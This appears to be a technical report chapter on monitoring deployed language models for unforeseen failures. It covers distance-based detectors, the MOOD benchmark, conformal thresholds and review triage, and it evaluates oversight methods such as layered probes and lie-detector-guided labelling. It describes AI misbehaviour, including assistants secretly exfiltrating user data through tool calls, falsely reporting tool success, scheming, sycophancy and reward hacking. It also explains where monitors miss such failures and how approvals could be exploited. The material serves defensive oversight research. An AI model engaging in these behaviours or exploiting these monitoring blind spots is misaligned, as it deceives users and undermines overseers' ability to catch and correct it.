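Feng and colleagues could not test existing guard models on unforeseen failures, because developers had already trained those models on huge safety datasets. Any new failure the researchers found would also soon become training data for the next generation of models. They therefore trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and about 534,000 general instruction-following examples.

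MOOD's seven test sets each contain one kind of failure that the training data lacks. Four of them, which cover jailbreaks, insecure code and two kinds of deceptive tool use, also have unusual prompts. In one example of deceptive tool use, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails the user's profile and conversation history to someone else before answering. The other three sets pair ordinary prompts with strange replies: scheming, extreme sycophancy, and attempts to push the user into harmful behaviour.

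To check for leaks, a language model searched samples of the training and test data for each failure's defining feature. It found the feature in at least 92.8% of the conversations in each test set. In the training data the share was usually around 1% or less and never above 7.8%, and most of these matches were false positives. This check is sensible for any developer, since a few forgotten examples in the reference set can make an "unforeseen" failure familiar.

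They then combined the guard's score with a distance:

combined score = guard score + *λ* × distance

The weight *λ* scales the Mahalanobis distance to make it comparable to the guard score, since distances in these experiments typically ranged from 50 to 100 and guard scores were much smaller. Suppose an unfamiliar failure has a guard score of −2 and a distance of 95, while a familiar safe conversation has a guard score of −1 and a distance of 60. The guard score alone ranks the safe conversation as more suspicious. With *λ* = 0.05, the combined scores are 2.75 for the failure and 2 for the safe conversation, so the failure correctly ranks as more suspicious.

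If *λ* is too large, the distance outweighs the guard score. With *λ* = 0.2, a familiar unsafe conversation with a guard score of 4 and a distance of 55 gets a combined score of 15. A strange but safe conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 100 gets a higher score, 17. Feng and colleagues chose the largest *λ* that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They did not use any of the seven held-out failures to choose it, since that would have spoiled the test.

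These were the recalls with Gemma 2 9B at a 1% false positive rate:

| Test set | Guard | Guard and Mahalanobis | Guard, Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Invented tools and false reports | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
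| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Without the familiar unsafe conversations, the guard's average is 31.3%. Adding Mahalanobis distance raises it to 38.1%, and adding perplexity as well raises it to 39.2%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers report the gap between known and novel attacks next to their main result. For this guard, the equivalent gap is between 90.8% and 31.3%.

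Adding perplexity raised the average slightly but undid most of the progress on deceptive tool use and insecure code. Perplexity helps detect flattery, which contains many surprising words, but it misses most false reports about tools, so averaging the two detectors' scores probably weakened the distance signal. An overseer who cares most about failures that the guard misses completely should prefer the middle column, despite its lower average.

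No method reached 20% on any of the three hardest sets. The best result was 14.7% on hidden tool calls, from a general instruction-following model that rated each conversation against written principles. But it caught only 50.1% of familiar unsafe conversations. An ensemble of five guard models did no better on average than a single one, because their scores were highly correlated.

The best combination also depends on the false positive rate. In another comparison, whose figures at 1% differ slightly from those in the table, adding Mahalanobis distance raised the guard's average recall by 1.2 percentage points at a rate of 0.5%, by 4.3 points at 1% and by 12.2 points at 2%. At 0.5%, adding perplexity helped more. A developer should therefore test a score at the false positive rate at which it will be used. Low rates require a large sample. About 22 of MOOD's 2,160 ordinary safe conversations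 score above a 1% threshold, but only about two would score above a 0.1% threshold.

Larger models helped, but not consistently. With the Qwen2.5 models, the guard's average recall rose from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding both detectors to the smallest model raised recall to 36.7%, about the same gain as making the guard 20 times larger. With Gemma 2, the guard and detectors together improved from 34.8% at 2 billion parameters to 45.7% at 9 billion, but fell to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. Larger models showed no sign of improvement on invented tools and false reports, of which the Qwen combination caught less than 1% at every size.

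### Harmless but unfamiliar inputs

A false positive rate of 1% applies only to conversations like those used to set the threshold. Feng and colleagues found that the guard alone flagged none of MOOD's safe Swahili conversations, while the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9% and the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%.

Even a small amount of acceptable traffic in a language missing from the reference set can overwhelm reviewers. If 2% of acceptable conversations are in that language and have a false positive rate of 98.4%, while the rest have the 1% rate found in the test, the overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 98.4%, or about 2.9%. Reviewers would get nearly three times as many false alarms as expected from the test.

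Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced the share flagged to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%. This is encouraging for any system that returns reviewed cases to its reference set. But MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the experiment does not show whether the 20 examples would also prevent a failure in Swahili from being flagged. A developer should include both harmful and harmless cases of each new kind in the test.

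Language is also an easy kind of novelty to recognise and fix. A stricter test would include harmless versions of the failures, such as an assistant honestly reporting a tool error. Without them, a detector that flagged every error message would seem good at catching lies about errors. If reviewers have never checked a conversation with a tool error, it makes sense to flag both the honest reply and the false one, but the developer still needs to know how many honest replies will end up in the review queue.

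### Matching for length

Failures and acceptable cases often differ in length, and many scores change with length for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Saghir tested this on text messages, where spam was on average 2.34 times as long as normal messages. The method sorts the texts into ten groups by length, then draws equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each group. A score that responds only to length should then have an AUROC close to 0.5.

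Saghir adapted three published scores and compared them with a Mahalanobis distance based on nine measurements of how activations change between layers and vary across tokens. These were the AUROCs before and after matching:

| Score | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after | Spam, before | Spam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of token activations and drift between layers | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.919 | 0.530 |
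| Distance from stored examples | 0.839 | 0.626 | 0.890 | 0.828 |
| Variation in distance from layer to layer | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.528 | 0.805 |
| Distance based on nine measurements | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

Before matching, the first score looked like the best spam detector and the third did no better than chance. After matching, the first was close to useless and the third did reasonably well, so a developer who skipped matching would have chosen the wrong score.

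Matching discards texts that have no counterpart of similar length, so the result applies only to the lengths that both groups share. Matching left only 118 messages, or 30% of the spam collection.

Sometimes length is also a real warning sign. In one dataset examined in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), a model invented facts in 27% of its shortest responses and 85% of its longest. Matching responses by length would hide this, so a developer should report results before and after matching, along with the AUROC of length alone. If length does as well as the score, reviewers can read the longest responses without computing the score. In the same paper, response length had no consistent link to the uncertainty scores tested, so the problem does not affect every score.

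Reply length can also distort the verdicts. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random errors in the verdicts do not favour any score, but errors that correlate with a score bias its AUROC. If tired reviewers wrongly reject long replies, for example, a score that rises with length will seem to predict failures because it predicts the reviewers' mistakes.

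Santilli and colleagues found this effect in the automatic measures that researchers use to mark answers. Length alone was competitive with other scores at predicting errors when the measure compared the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers. The language model's judgments were also among the closest to those of people, who checked 450 answers. However, Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to compute the score and judge the answers, because its errors could then affect both.

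### When failures form a tight group

Some scores still performed poorly after length matching. Saghir trained a simple classifier on the nine measurements, using tweets labelled as hate speech or normal. On new tweets of matched length, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.644. Mahalanobis distance from the normal tweets, computed from the same measurements, had an AUROC of 0.444. The measurements contained useful information, but the distance tended to rank hateful tweets as slightly more normal than normal ones. Results were similar for toxic messages to a chatbot, with 0.656 for the classifier and 0.457 for the distance.

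The explanation comes from splitting a group's average squared distance into two parts:

average of *d*² = (*ν* − *μ*)ᵀ*P*(*ν* − *μ*) + tr(*PC*)

Here *μ* is the centre of the reference set, and *P* is the inverse of its covariance matrix, computed after adding a small constant to each variance. The group being scored has centre *ν* and covariance *C*. The first term is the squared distance between the two centres. The second term measures how widely the group is spread around its own centre, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

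For example, suppose there is a single measurement, with a reference centre of 0 and *P* = 1. Two new normal texts lie at −3 and 3, so their centre is 0 and their spread is 9. Two hateful texts lie at 0 and 2, so their centre is 1 and their spread is 1. The average squared distance from the reference centre is 0 + 9 = 9 for the normal texts and 1 + 1 = 2 for the hateful ones. The hateful group's centre is farther from the reference centre, but both hateful texts are closer to it than either normal text.

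The real tweets followed this pattern. Compared with normal tweets, hateful tweets averaged 0.38 higher on the centre term and 2.08 lower on the spread term, so their average squared distance was 1.69 lower (the figures are rounded). Spam was higher on both terms, so distance worked for spam. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar reversal with images.

To test the role of spread, Saghir moved each anomalous point directly away from or towards its group's centre until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam. This adjustment can't be used to fix the score, because it requires knowing which texts are anomalous and it worsens results on some tasks.

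The reversal also appeared in two tests whose settings Saghir had fixed beforehand. The AUROC was 0.467 for toxic comments on news articles and 0.435 for ironic tweets. Distance to the ten nearest neighbours was also reversed for the ironic tweets. Of ten other collections, five gave results above chance and five were inconclusive. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the reversal may be more common or less common in larger ones.

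A score that detects one kind of anomaly well may detect another poorly. On one set of length-matched texts, nearest-neighbour distance in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.925 for spam and 0.336 for toxic messages, while perplexity had 0.298 for spam and 0.591 for toxic messages. A developer who tested both scores on only one of these kinds of message would choose the score that does worse on the other.

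### Models with planted errors

Another way to test a detector is to train a model to make particular mistakes. Mallen and colleagues created "quirky" models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make a systematic error when the name is Bob. For example, when a prompt with Bob's name asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model answers according to whether the city is east of the prime meridian.

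The detector's reference set contained only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, which imitates a checked set made up of easy cases. The detector then had to distinguish the hardest quarter of Bob's questions from the hardest quarter of Alice's. It applied Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of probes at every layer, and its average AUROC was 0.95.

That figure is probably too optimistic, because every reference prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by noticing a new name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each role. The reference prompts contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used 12 others of each kind. With the same detector, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition, and often made it much worse on other tasks.

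They tested many detectors on two models. These are the average AUROCs by task:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.864–0.962 | 0.890–0.971 |
| Population of a city | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.488 | 0.528 |

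Some of the low scores have explanations other than a weak detection method. Llama had not properly learned Bob's errors on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little to detect. On the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers in the easy set were "true" and over 99% in the hard set were "false". Llama had learned Bob's errors on the population and sentiment tasks, but detection on both was still close to chance.

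No detector worked on every model and task. The local outlier factor, applied to activations, had an average AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test cases did better, with a best average of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Like the batch version of the influence score, these detectors may not help with the first failure of a given kind.

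Choosing a detector after seeing the results would make detection look much better than an overseer could expect, because the overseer can't know in advance which detector will do best. For sentiment with Llama, the best AUROC was 0.741, while the average was 0.528. Running several detectors at once is of limited help because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors based on how much each part of the model affects the answer were more independent, but simply combining them with activation-based detectors brought no improvement.

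The detectors also did not respond specifically to wrong answers. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right result, so he and Alice agree on some questions. On Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.841 for those questions and 0.807 for the ones on which they disagree, so it was detecting the change of role whether or not the answer was wrong. Mistral also never properly learned Bob's errors in modular addition, yet the average AUROC on that task was 0.878, so the detectors must have been responding to something else, perhaps the names.

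### What each kind of test can show

Planted errors are a good test of whether a detector notices a change in how a model reaches its answers, because researchers know exactly which cases the change affects. Researchers can also alter one detail at a time, as Johnston and colleagues did with the names. The weakness, as with planted backdoors, is that a simple cue switches the model from one behaviour to the other, and a mistake that nobody planted may have no such cue.

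Testing on held-out failures comes closer to the problem an overseer faces. MOOD covers a wide range of behaviour and controls what the monitors had learned, but it includes only failures that someone had already discovered. Each set of failures also has its own style, so detectors may achieve high recall partly by recognising the style. The low recall on deceptive tool use is more informative, because the detectors missed many of these failures despite any help from style.

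Relabelled text collections are the weakest evidence about oversight. Their labels describe the text rather than the model's response to it, so a hateful message counts as anomalous even if the model handles it perfectly. The collections are still useful for finding scores that depend on text length or rank cases backwards, and using them takes far less work than collecting real failures. A developer could test scores on them first and run the more laborious tests only on the scores that pass.

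None of these studies measures distance from responses that people have checked. Feng and colleagues used a judge model's labels, and Saghir used texts labelled as normal. The easy questions in the "quirky" experiments come closest, because someone could verify the answers, but no reviewer had examined the model's responses to them. It is still unknown how well any of these scores finds gaps in a real set of checked responses, where coverage is uneven and some verdicts are wrong.

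A developer with enough reviewed conversations could test the score in two ways. The first is to remove every reviewed conversation of one kind, such as those with tool errors, and see whether the score then treats new conversations of that kind as uncovered. The second is to have reviewers who don't know the scores judge equal numbers of distant and nearby deployment inputs, matched for length. The second test takes a lot of reviewing when failures are rare. If 1% of distant inputs and 0.2% of nearby ones are failures, reviewing 500 of each would find about five failures among the distant inputs and one among the nearby ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing 2,000 of each would find about 20 and four, which would be fairly convincing.

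## Setting thresholds and sending cases to reviewers

Once a score has passed such tests, the developer has to decide how high it must be before a person reads the conversation. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also sends reviewers more harmless conversations. The right level depends on how the score varies across acceptable conversations and on how many conversations people have time to read.

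### Thresholds from approved cases

The simplest threshold is a quantile, a cut-off that a chosen share of past scores exceed. A developer with 1,000 approved conversations who wants to flag 1% of acceptable traffic could set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. These conversations must not be in the reference set that the detector measures distance from. Otherwise each would be its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, so the threshold would be zero and the detector would flag nearly everything.

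Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, adds a guarantee to this idea. It gives each new conversation a p-value based on *n* held-out approved cases:

*p* = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new score) / (*n* + 1)

If 12 of 999 held-out cases score at least as high as a new conversation, the conversation's p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The detector flags a conversation when *p* is at most *α*, the chosen false positive rate. With *α* = 0.01, it would not flag this one.

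If an acceptable new conversation comes from the same source as the 999 held-out ones, the detector flags it with probability at most *α*. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. This holds for any score, including distances, kernel variances and influence scores, and does not require a Gaussian distribution.

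The 1% false positive rate is an average over all the held-out samples the developer might have drawn. For any one sample of 999 cases, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 cases, it will usually be between almost zero and 3.7%. With fewer than 99, the p-value can never be as low as 0.01, so the detector would flag nothing.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it perfectly and catch 1% of the failures.

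The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the held-out cases and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. Random samples from unchanging traffic are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the held-out cases are test prompts and the new one is a real conversation, or if the held-out cases are from last year and people have since found new uses for the model. The guarantee can then fail badly. In MOOD, a threshold meant to flag 1% of acceptable cases flagged 98.4% of the safe Swahili conversations.

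Only the held-out cases need to resemble current traffic. The developer can choose the reference set in any way, for example by checking the most distant inputs first, as long as the set is fixed before calibration starts. Separate thresholds for each language or type of task would keep the false positive rate at 1% within each group, but every group would need at least 99 approved cases of its own.

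A developer might prefer to limit the share of flags that are false alarms. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by requiring smaller p-values when there are more cases to test. To flag 50 of a million conversations with at most 10% false alarms on average, each flagged conversation must have a p-value no higher than 50 × 0.1 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005. A p-value that low is possible only with at least 199,999 held-out cases, many more than people are likely to check.

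### Thresholds for batches of inputs

Some monitors compare a whole batch of recent inputs with the reference data. One of these, SafeML, measures the distance between each input feature's distribution in the batch and its distribution in the training set. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) works out thresholds for SafeML. The system collects more inputs if the distance is slightly above the threshold, and can hand control to a human operator if it is far above.

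Farhad and colleagues set the starting threshold at the distance between the inputs that a model misclassified and a sample of the training data. In a driving simulator, misclassified inputs were much farther from the training sample than correctly classified ones, but the misclassified group was also much smaller, which can affect the distance. Their traffic-sign classifier was 99.73% accurate and made too few mistakes to test the method, so they reduced its accuracy to 97.5% by leaving out one type of sign.

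The batch size came from a power analysis, which calculates how many inputs a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in an average, with a 5% false positive rate, a monitor with a very large reference set needs about 32 inputs. It needs about 196 to detect a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation.

A batch monitor could alert an overseer when people start using a model in a new way, but it would probably miss a handful of failures among a million conversations, because they would hardly change the distribution. An overseer also has no examples of unforeseen failures to use in setting the starting threshold.

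### Thresholds from review capacity

Ten reviewers who each read 50 conversations a day can handle 500, so another option is to send them the 500 conversations with the highest scores each day. At a service with a million conversations a day, the false positive rate would be at most 0.05%. Feng and colleagues found that adding Mahalanobis distance to a guard model helped much less at 0.5% than at 1%, and they did not test rates as low as 0.05%.

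The threshold also changes with the traffic. If thousands of people start asking for help in a language that reviewers have never checked, their conversations could take all 500 places until the surge ends. The developer could prevent this by reserving places, for instance 250 for distant inputs, 150 for high guard scores and 100 for a random sample, and by limiting how many places any one group of similar conversations can take. If the developer also kept a fixed threshold alongside the daily limit, it could count the flagged cases that nobody had time to read.

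### Which cases benefit most from review

The most distant conversations are not always the best use of a reviewer's time. The expected benefit of a review is roughly

chance of failure × chance that the reviewer recognises it × harm that review could prevent − cost of the review

With invented numbers, harm in arbitrary units and the cost left out, three conversations might compare like this:

| Conversation | Chance of failure | Chance of recognising it | Harm | Benefit |
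|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poem in a rare dialect | 2% | 90% | 1 | 0.018 |
| An agent deletes files after a new kind of tool error | 1% | 80% | 100 | 0.8 |
| A proof in a specialised field of mathematics | 20% | 5% | 10 | 0.1 |

The file deletion should be reviewed first, even though the poem may be farthest from the checked set. A generalist would probably waste time on the proof, but a mathematician with an 80% chance of spotting a mistake would raise the benefit of reviewing it to 1.6, the highest of the three.

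Distance affects only the chance of failure, and the developer has to measure how much. One way is to sort reviewed conversations into bands by distance and calculate the failure rate in each. If the rate is the same in every band, distance should not affect the order of the queue. Reviewing a conversation is also more valuable if thousands like it arrive every day, because one careful verdict is then evidence about all of them.

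Machine-learning researchers study a similar choice under the name *learning to defer*. They train a model together with a rule that decides whether the model or a person should handle each input. The person should take it when

expected human error + cost of asking < expected model error

Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of similar inputs, a person is wrong on 3%, and asking the person counts as an extra 2% error rate. The person should take the input, because their total of 5% is lower than the model's 8%. If the person is wrong on 15%, the model should handle it.

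Such a rule learns from past cases in which both the model's and the person's errors are known, so it is least reliable on inputs unlike any of those cases. Those are the inputs an overseer is looking for. A developer could use the rule for inputs close to the checked set and send some of the distant ones to people regardless of the rule's output, to find out how often the model and the person are each wrong on them. In most oversight, the person judges a response after the user has seen it, so review prevents harm mainly in later conversations. Holding back a risky action until someone approves it is worth the delay only when the stakes are high.

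### Combining distance with a guard model's score

A guard model looks for known kinds of bad behaviour, and distance from the checked set shows how little people know about a kind of input. With a threshold on each, there are four combinations:

| | Low guard score | High guard score |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to the checked set** | No individual review. Include in random audits. | Compare with the nearest approved and rejected cases. Send to an ordinary reviewer if they disagree with the guard. |
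| **Far from the checked set** | Group with similar cases and review examples from each group, starting with those where the stakes are highest. | Send to an experienced reviewer first. Hold back any action that would be hard to undo. |

A guard threshold and a distance threshold that each flag 1% of acceptable conversations can together flag up to 2%. A developer who wants a total of 1% could set each to flag 0.5%, or calibrate the combined rule on held-out cases.

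A low guard score is weak evidence that an input is harmless if the input is far from the checked set, because the input may also be unlike the guard's training data. The main reason to measure distance is to find these low-scoring, distant inputs, but most of them will turn out to be harmless.

Inputs close to approved cases can also be unsafe, because an approval covers one response and a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) measured this with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of risky requests. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe response to 4,923 of them in five attempts each, but 790 of these, or 16.0%, produced at least one in 150 attempts. For Google's Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 3.8%. The overall rate of unsafe responses hardly changed with more attempts (7.50% and 7.54% for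 Qwen), so an evaluator who looked only at that rate would have missed these prompts.

These numbers are unsurprising for rare failures, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing five attempts in a row (0.99⁵) and a 22% chance of passing 150 in a row.

Similarity can help choose which prompts to try again. The study trained a classifier on embeddings and other features of the text, and used it instead of a distance to rank the prompts that had passed five attempts. Among the tenth of Gemma's prompts with the highest predicted risk, 7.13% later failed, nearly twice the average, but most of the prompts that later failed were outside that tenth. A developer should therefore store the number of attempts with each approval, and give more weight to an approval based on 150 attempts than to one based on five.

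### Illustration: a million conversations a day

To illustrate how much work a detector could create, suppose a service has a million conversations a day, 100 of which contain serious failures. The detector has a 1% false positive rate and 45% recall, close to the average that Feng and colleagues found on MOOD when they added Mahalanobis distance to their Gemma 2 9B guard.

On an ordinary day, the detector flags 9,999 acceptable conversations and 45 failures, so fewer than one flag in 200 is a real failure. If a new harmless use grows to 1% of traffic, and the detector flags it at the same rate as the safe Swahili conversations in MOOD, that use alone produces 9,840 flags. After reviewers approve 20 examples of it and add them to the reference set, the number falls to 760, if the rate again matches the one found for Swahili.

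| Situation | False alarms | Failures flagged | Flags per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 9,999 | 45 | 223 |
| New harmless use appears | 19,739 | 45 | 440 |
| After 20 reviewed examples | 10,659 | 45 | 238 |

The estimate of 45 caught failures is probably too high, because the 45% recall is an average over very different kinds of failure, including familiar ones. If all 100 failures were invented tools and false reports like the playlist reply, the same detector would catch about three of them and raise 10,000 false alarms.

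At five minutes per conversation, reading the 19,784 flags in the middle row would take about 1,650 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour workdays. Lowering the false positive rate would reduce the work but also reduce recall.

### Reviewing one case from each group

A developer can reduce the work by clustering flags with similar representations and having reviewers read one from each group. In the illustration, the new use might form 20 groups and the other 9,944 flags might form 2,000 groups of about five. Reviewers would read 2,020 conversations in about 168 hours, a day's work for 21 people.

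The number of failures reviewers would find depends on whether the failures form separate groups. If the 45 failures make up nine groups of five, reviewers who read one conversation from each group will see an example from all nine. If each failure is instead grouped with four harmless conversations, reviewers who pick one conversation at random from each group have a one in five chance of picking the failure, so they would find about nine failures and miss the other 36.

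A group is likely to contain both failures and good behaviour when the two differ only in a small detail. For example, an honest report of a tool error and a false claim of success could end up in the same group. It may help to review the conversation with the highest guard score in each group instead of the most typical one, to include the response in the comparison, and to read several conversations from groups where the stakes are high. Approval should apply only to the conversations in a group that someone has read.

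Clustering can also come after automated review. Sheahan had reasoning models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, work out whether the assistant had caused it, and then group the problems they found. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour. The groups also matched known differences between three ChatGPT models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o. The method does not use distance from a checked set, so it can find problems in familiar kinds of conversation. But it would miss a false report that leaves the user happy. In the illustration, selecting cases with a signal that doubles the failure rate would raise it only from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000.

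### Auditing the unflagged conversations

Reviewing flags gives no information about the failures that the detector missed. For that, people have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

On an ordinary day in the illustration, 55 failures remain among 989,956 unflagged conversations, or about one in 18,000. An audit of 1,000 of these conversations has a 95% chance of finding no failures. After a clean audit, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which allows up to about 2,960 missed failures a day. The detector caught 45 failures, so its recall could be anywhere from 1.5% to 100%.

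An audit of this size can still reveal common problems. If 1% of unflagged conversations contained a failure, reviewers would find about ten in the sample and almost certainly at least one. The audit could show that a new model has started making a frequent mistake that the detector misses.

Reviewers would have to read about 54,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the rare failures. If they read 1,000 a day for 30 days, they would find between one and two on average, with a 19% chance of finding none. These figures are correct only if reviewers recognise every failure they read. The developer can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are more harmful or more likely, such as those in which an agent can spend money, and then weighting the results by each group's share of traffic.

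### Layered monitoring at AI companies

Large AI companies use several layers of automated review before a person sees a case. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a description of the system it uses for its own internal traffic. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation come between the activation probes and the human response. The system is meant to let staff intervene before an incident gets worse.

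Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described similar cascades for detecting misuse. A probe on the model's activations screens the traffic, and a larger model examines exchanges with high scores. Probes suit this first stage because they reuse activations the model has already computed.

Adding a second stage to the illustration shows why these systems are attractive. An AI reviewer that forwards 90% of real failures and 5% of false alarms would reduce the 10,044 flags to about 540. About 40 of those would be real, so people would find a failure in roughly one case out of 13. But every stage also misses some failures, and later stages cannot recover conversations that the first did not flag. The final recall is 45% × 90%, or about 40%.

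A layered system therefore needs a way to check activity that the first layer did not flag. OpenAI tests its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (in which people deliberately try to defeat the monitors) and audits of current internal traffic. Sending a random share of unflagged activity to the later layers would provide a continuous check and take less of people's time than a human audit, but it would miss whatever the AI reviewer misses.

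OpenAI's LASER stands for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively. The name suggests that a logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum of numbers into a probability, uses embeddings to select conversations for evaluation, and that the results are used to repeat the process. Such a method can find more conversations like those already labelled, but there is no particular reason to expect the classifier to give a high score to a conversation unlike all of them.

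As described, these company systems rely on trained classifiers and AI reviewers, and none uses distance from a checked set. SafeML uses distance, but from training data. A developer who adds a distance score should run it alongside the probes on all traffic, so that it has a chance of revealing failures the probes miss.

The later layers can use a lot of computation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the evaluation group METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files from an unsanctioned message board. METR used AI to analyse them and spent roughly $400,000 on model use for this one incident.

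AI reviewers raise false alarms too. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. There were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of the flags were correct. That share depends heavily on how common the misbehaviour is. If a reviewer catches 98% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, 99% of its flags will be correct when half of all cases are bad, but only about 1% will be correct when one in 10,000 is.

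### Sending suspected lies to trusted reviewers

Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD) relies on a trained detector to decide who reviews what. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. SOLiD applies to preference training, in which people or models choose the better of two responses and a language model learns from those choices. A reviewer who believes a lie may teach the model to lie more.

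SOLiD works in four steps:

1. Train a probe on the activations of the model's middle layer, using responses labelled truthful or deceptive.
2. Run the probe on each response that needs a preference label.
3. Send responses with high scores to an expensive, trusted reviewer and the rest to a cheaper reviewer who makes more mistakes.
4. Train the model on the resulting preferences.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested SOLiD on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers to the same question. They set the probe to catch 99% of the lies in the fine-tuning data, then measured undetected deception, meaning lies that get past the probe. The rate fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Catching almost all the lies in the fine-tuning data therefore did not guarantee an honest model, even at the larger size.

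The main weakness was unfamiliar data. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, these were the shares of honest responses that different probes wrongly flagged:

| Probe's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the fine-tuning data | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other sources | 3.7–14% | 43–67% |

Out of 10,000 honest responses from the Qwen model, the trusted reviewers would have to read 190 in the first case and up to 6,700 in the second. In another test, the researchers trained a probe on text written by other models and used it on an 8-billion-parameter model's own responses. At high recall, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful responses.

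A developer could use a distance score to detect such a mismatch before relying on the probe's flags. If most new responses are far from the probe's training data, the probe needs new examples first. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend matching the two sets of data and collecting varied examples before moving to larger models.

A version of SOLiD without trusted reviewers gives every flagged response a negative reward. It worked almost as well as the version with reviewers when the probe rarely flagged honest responses. This approach would be a poor choice for distance scores, because most distant inputs are harmless and penalising the responses to them would teach the model to do badly on anything new. It could also teach the model to make its activations look ordinary. SOLiD reduces that risk by using the probe only when labelling the data, and by penalising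 the model for changing its responses too much.

The test was easier than most real oversight because a monitor could easily spot each lie by reading the conversation. The trusted reviewer could also judge every case, which real overseers can't assume of their reviewers.

### Adding reviewed cases

Adding reviewed cases to the checked set reduces repeated false alarms, but it can also hide failures. For example, after reviewers approve an honest report of a tool error, a false claim of success in a very similar conversation may be too close to the approved case to be sent for review.

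Before adding a batch of approvals, a developer can recompute the scores of known failures with the batch included and check whether any fall below the threshold. If some do, the approvals need a counterexample. The developer might add a rejected false report next to the approved honest one and flag any conversation closer to the rejected case. A new conversation at a distance of 0.3 from the approved case and 0.1 from the rejected one would then go to a reviewer, even though both distances are small.

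An attacker could exploit automatic additions by sending dozens of harmless requests in a strange format, waiting for reviewers to approve them, and then using the format for a harmful request. Limiting how many approvals can come from one account would make this harder, as would keeping some distant formats on the review list after their first approvals.

The developer also needs to recalibrate the threshold after each addition, since a larger reference set makes most distances smaller. This requires a fresh random sample of all traffic, flagged and unflagged, from which reviewers remove any failures. The daily audit can provide the unflagged part. A threshold based on the conversations that reviewers have just approved would be far too high, because those conversations reached the queue by having high scores.

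### Updating the model

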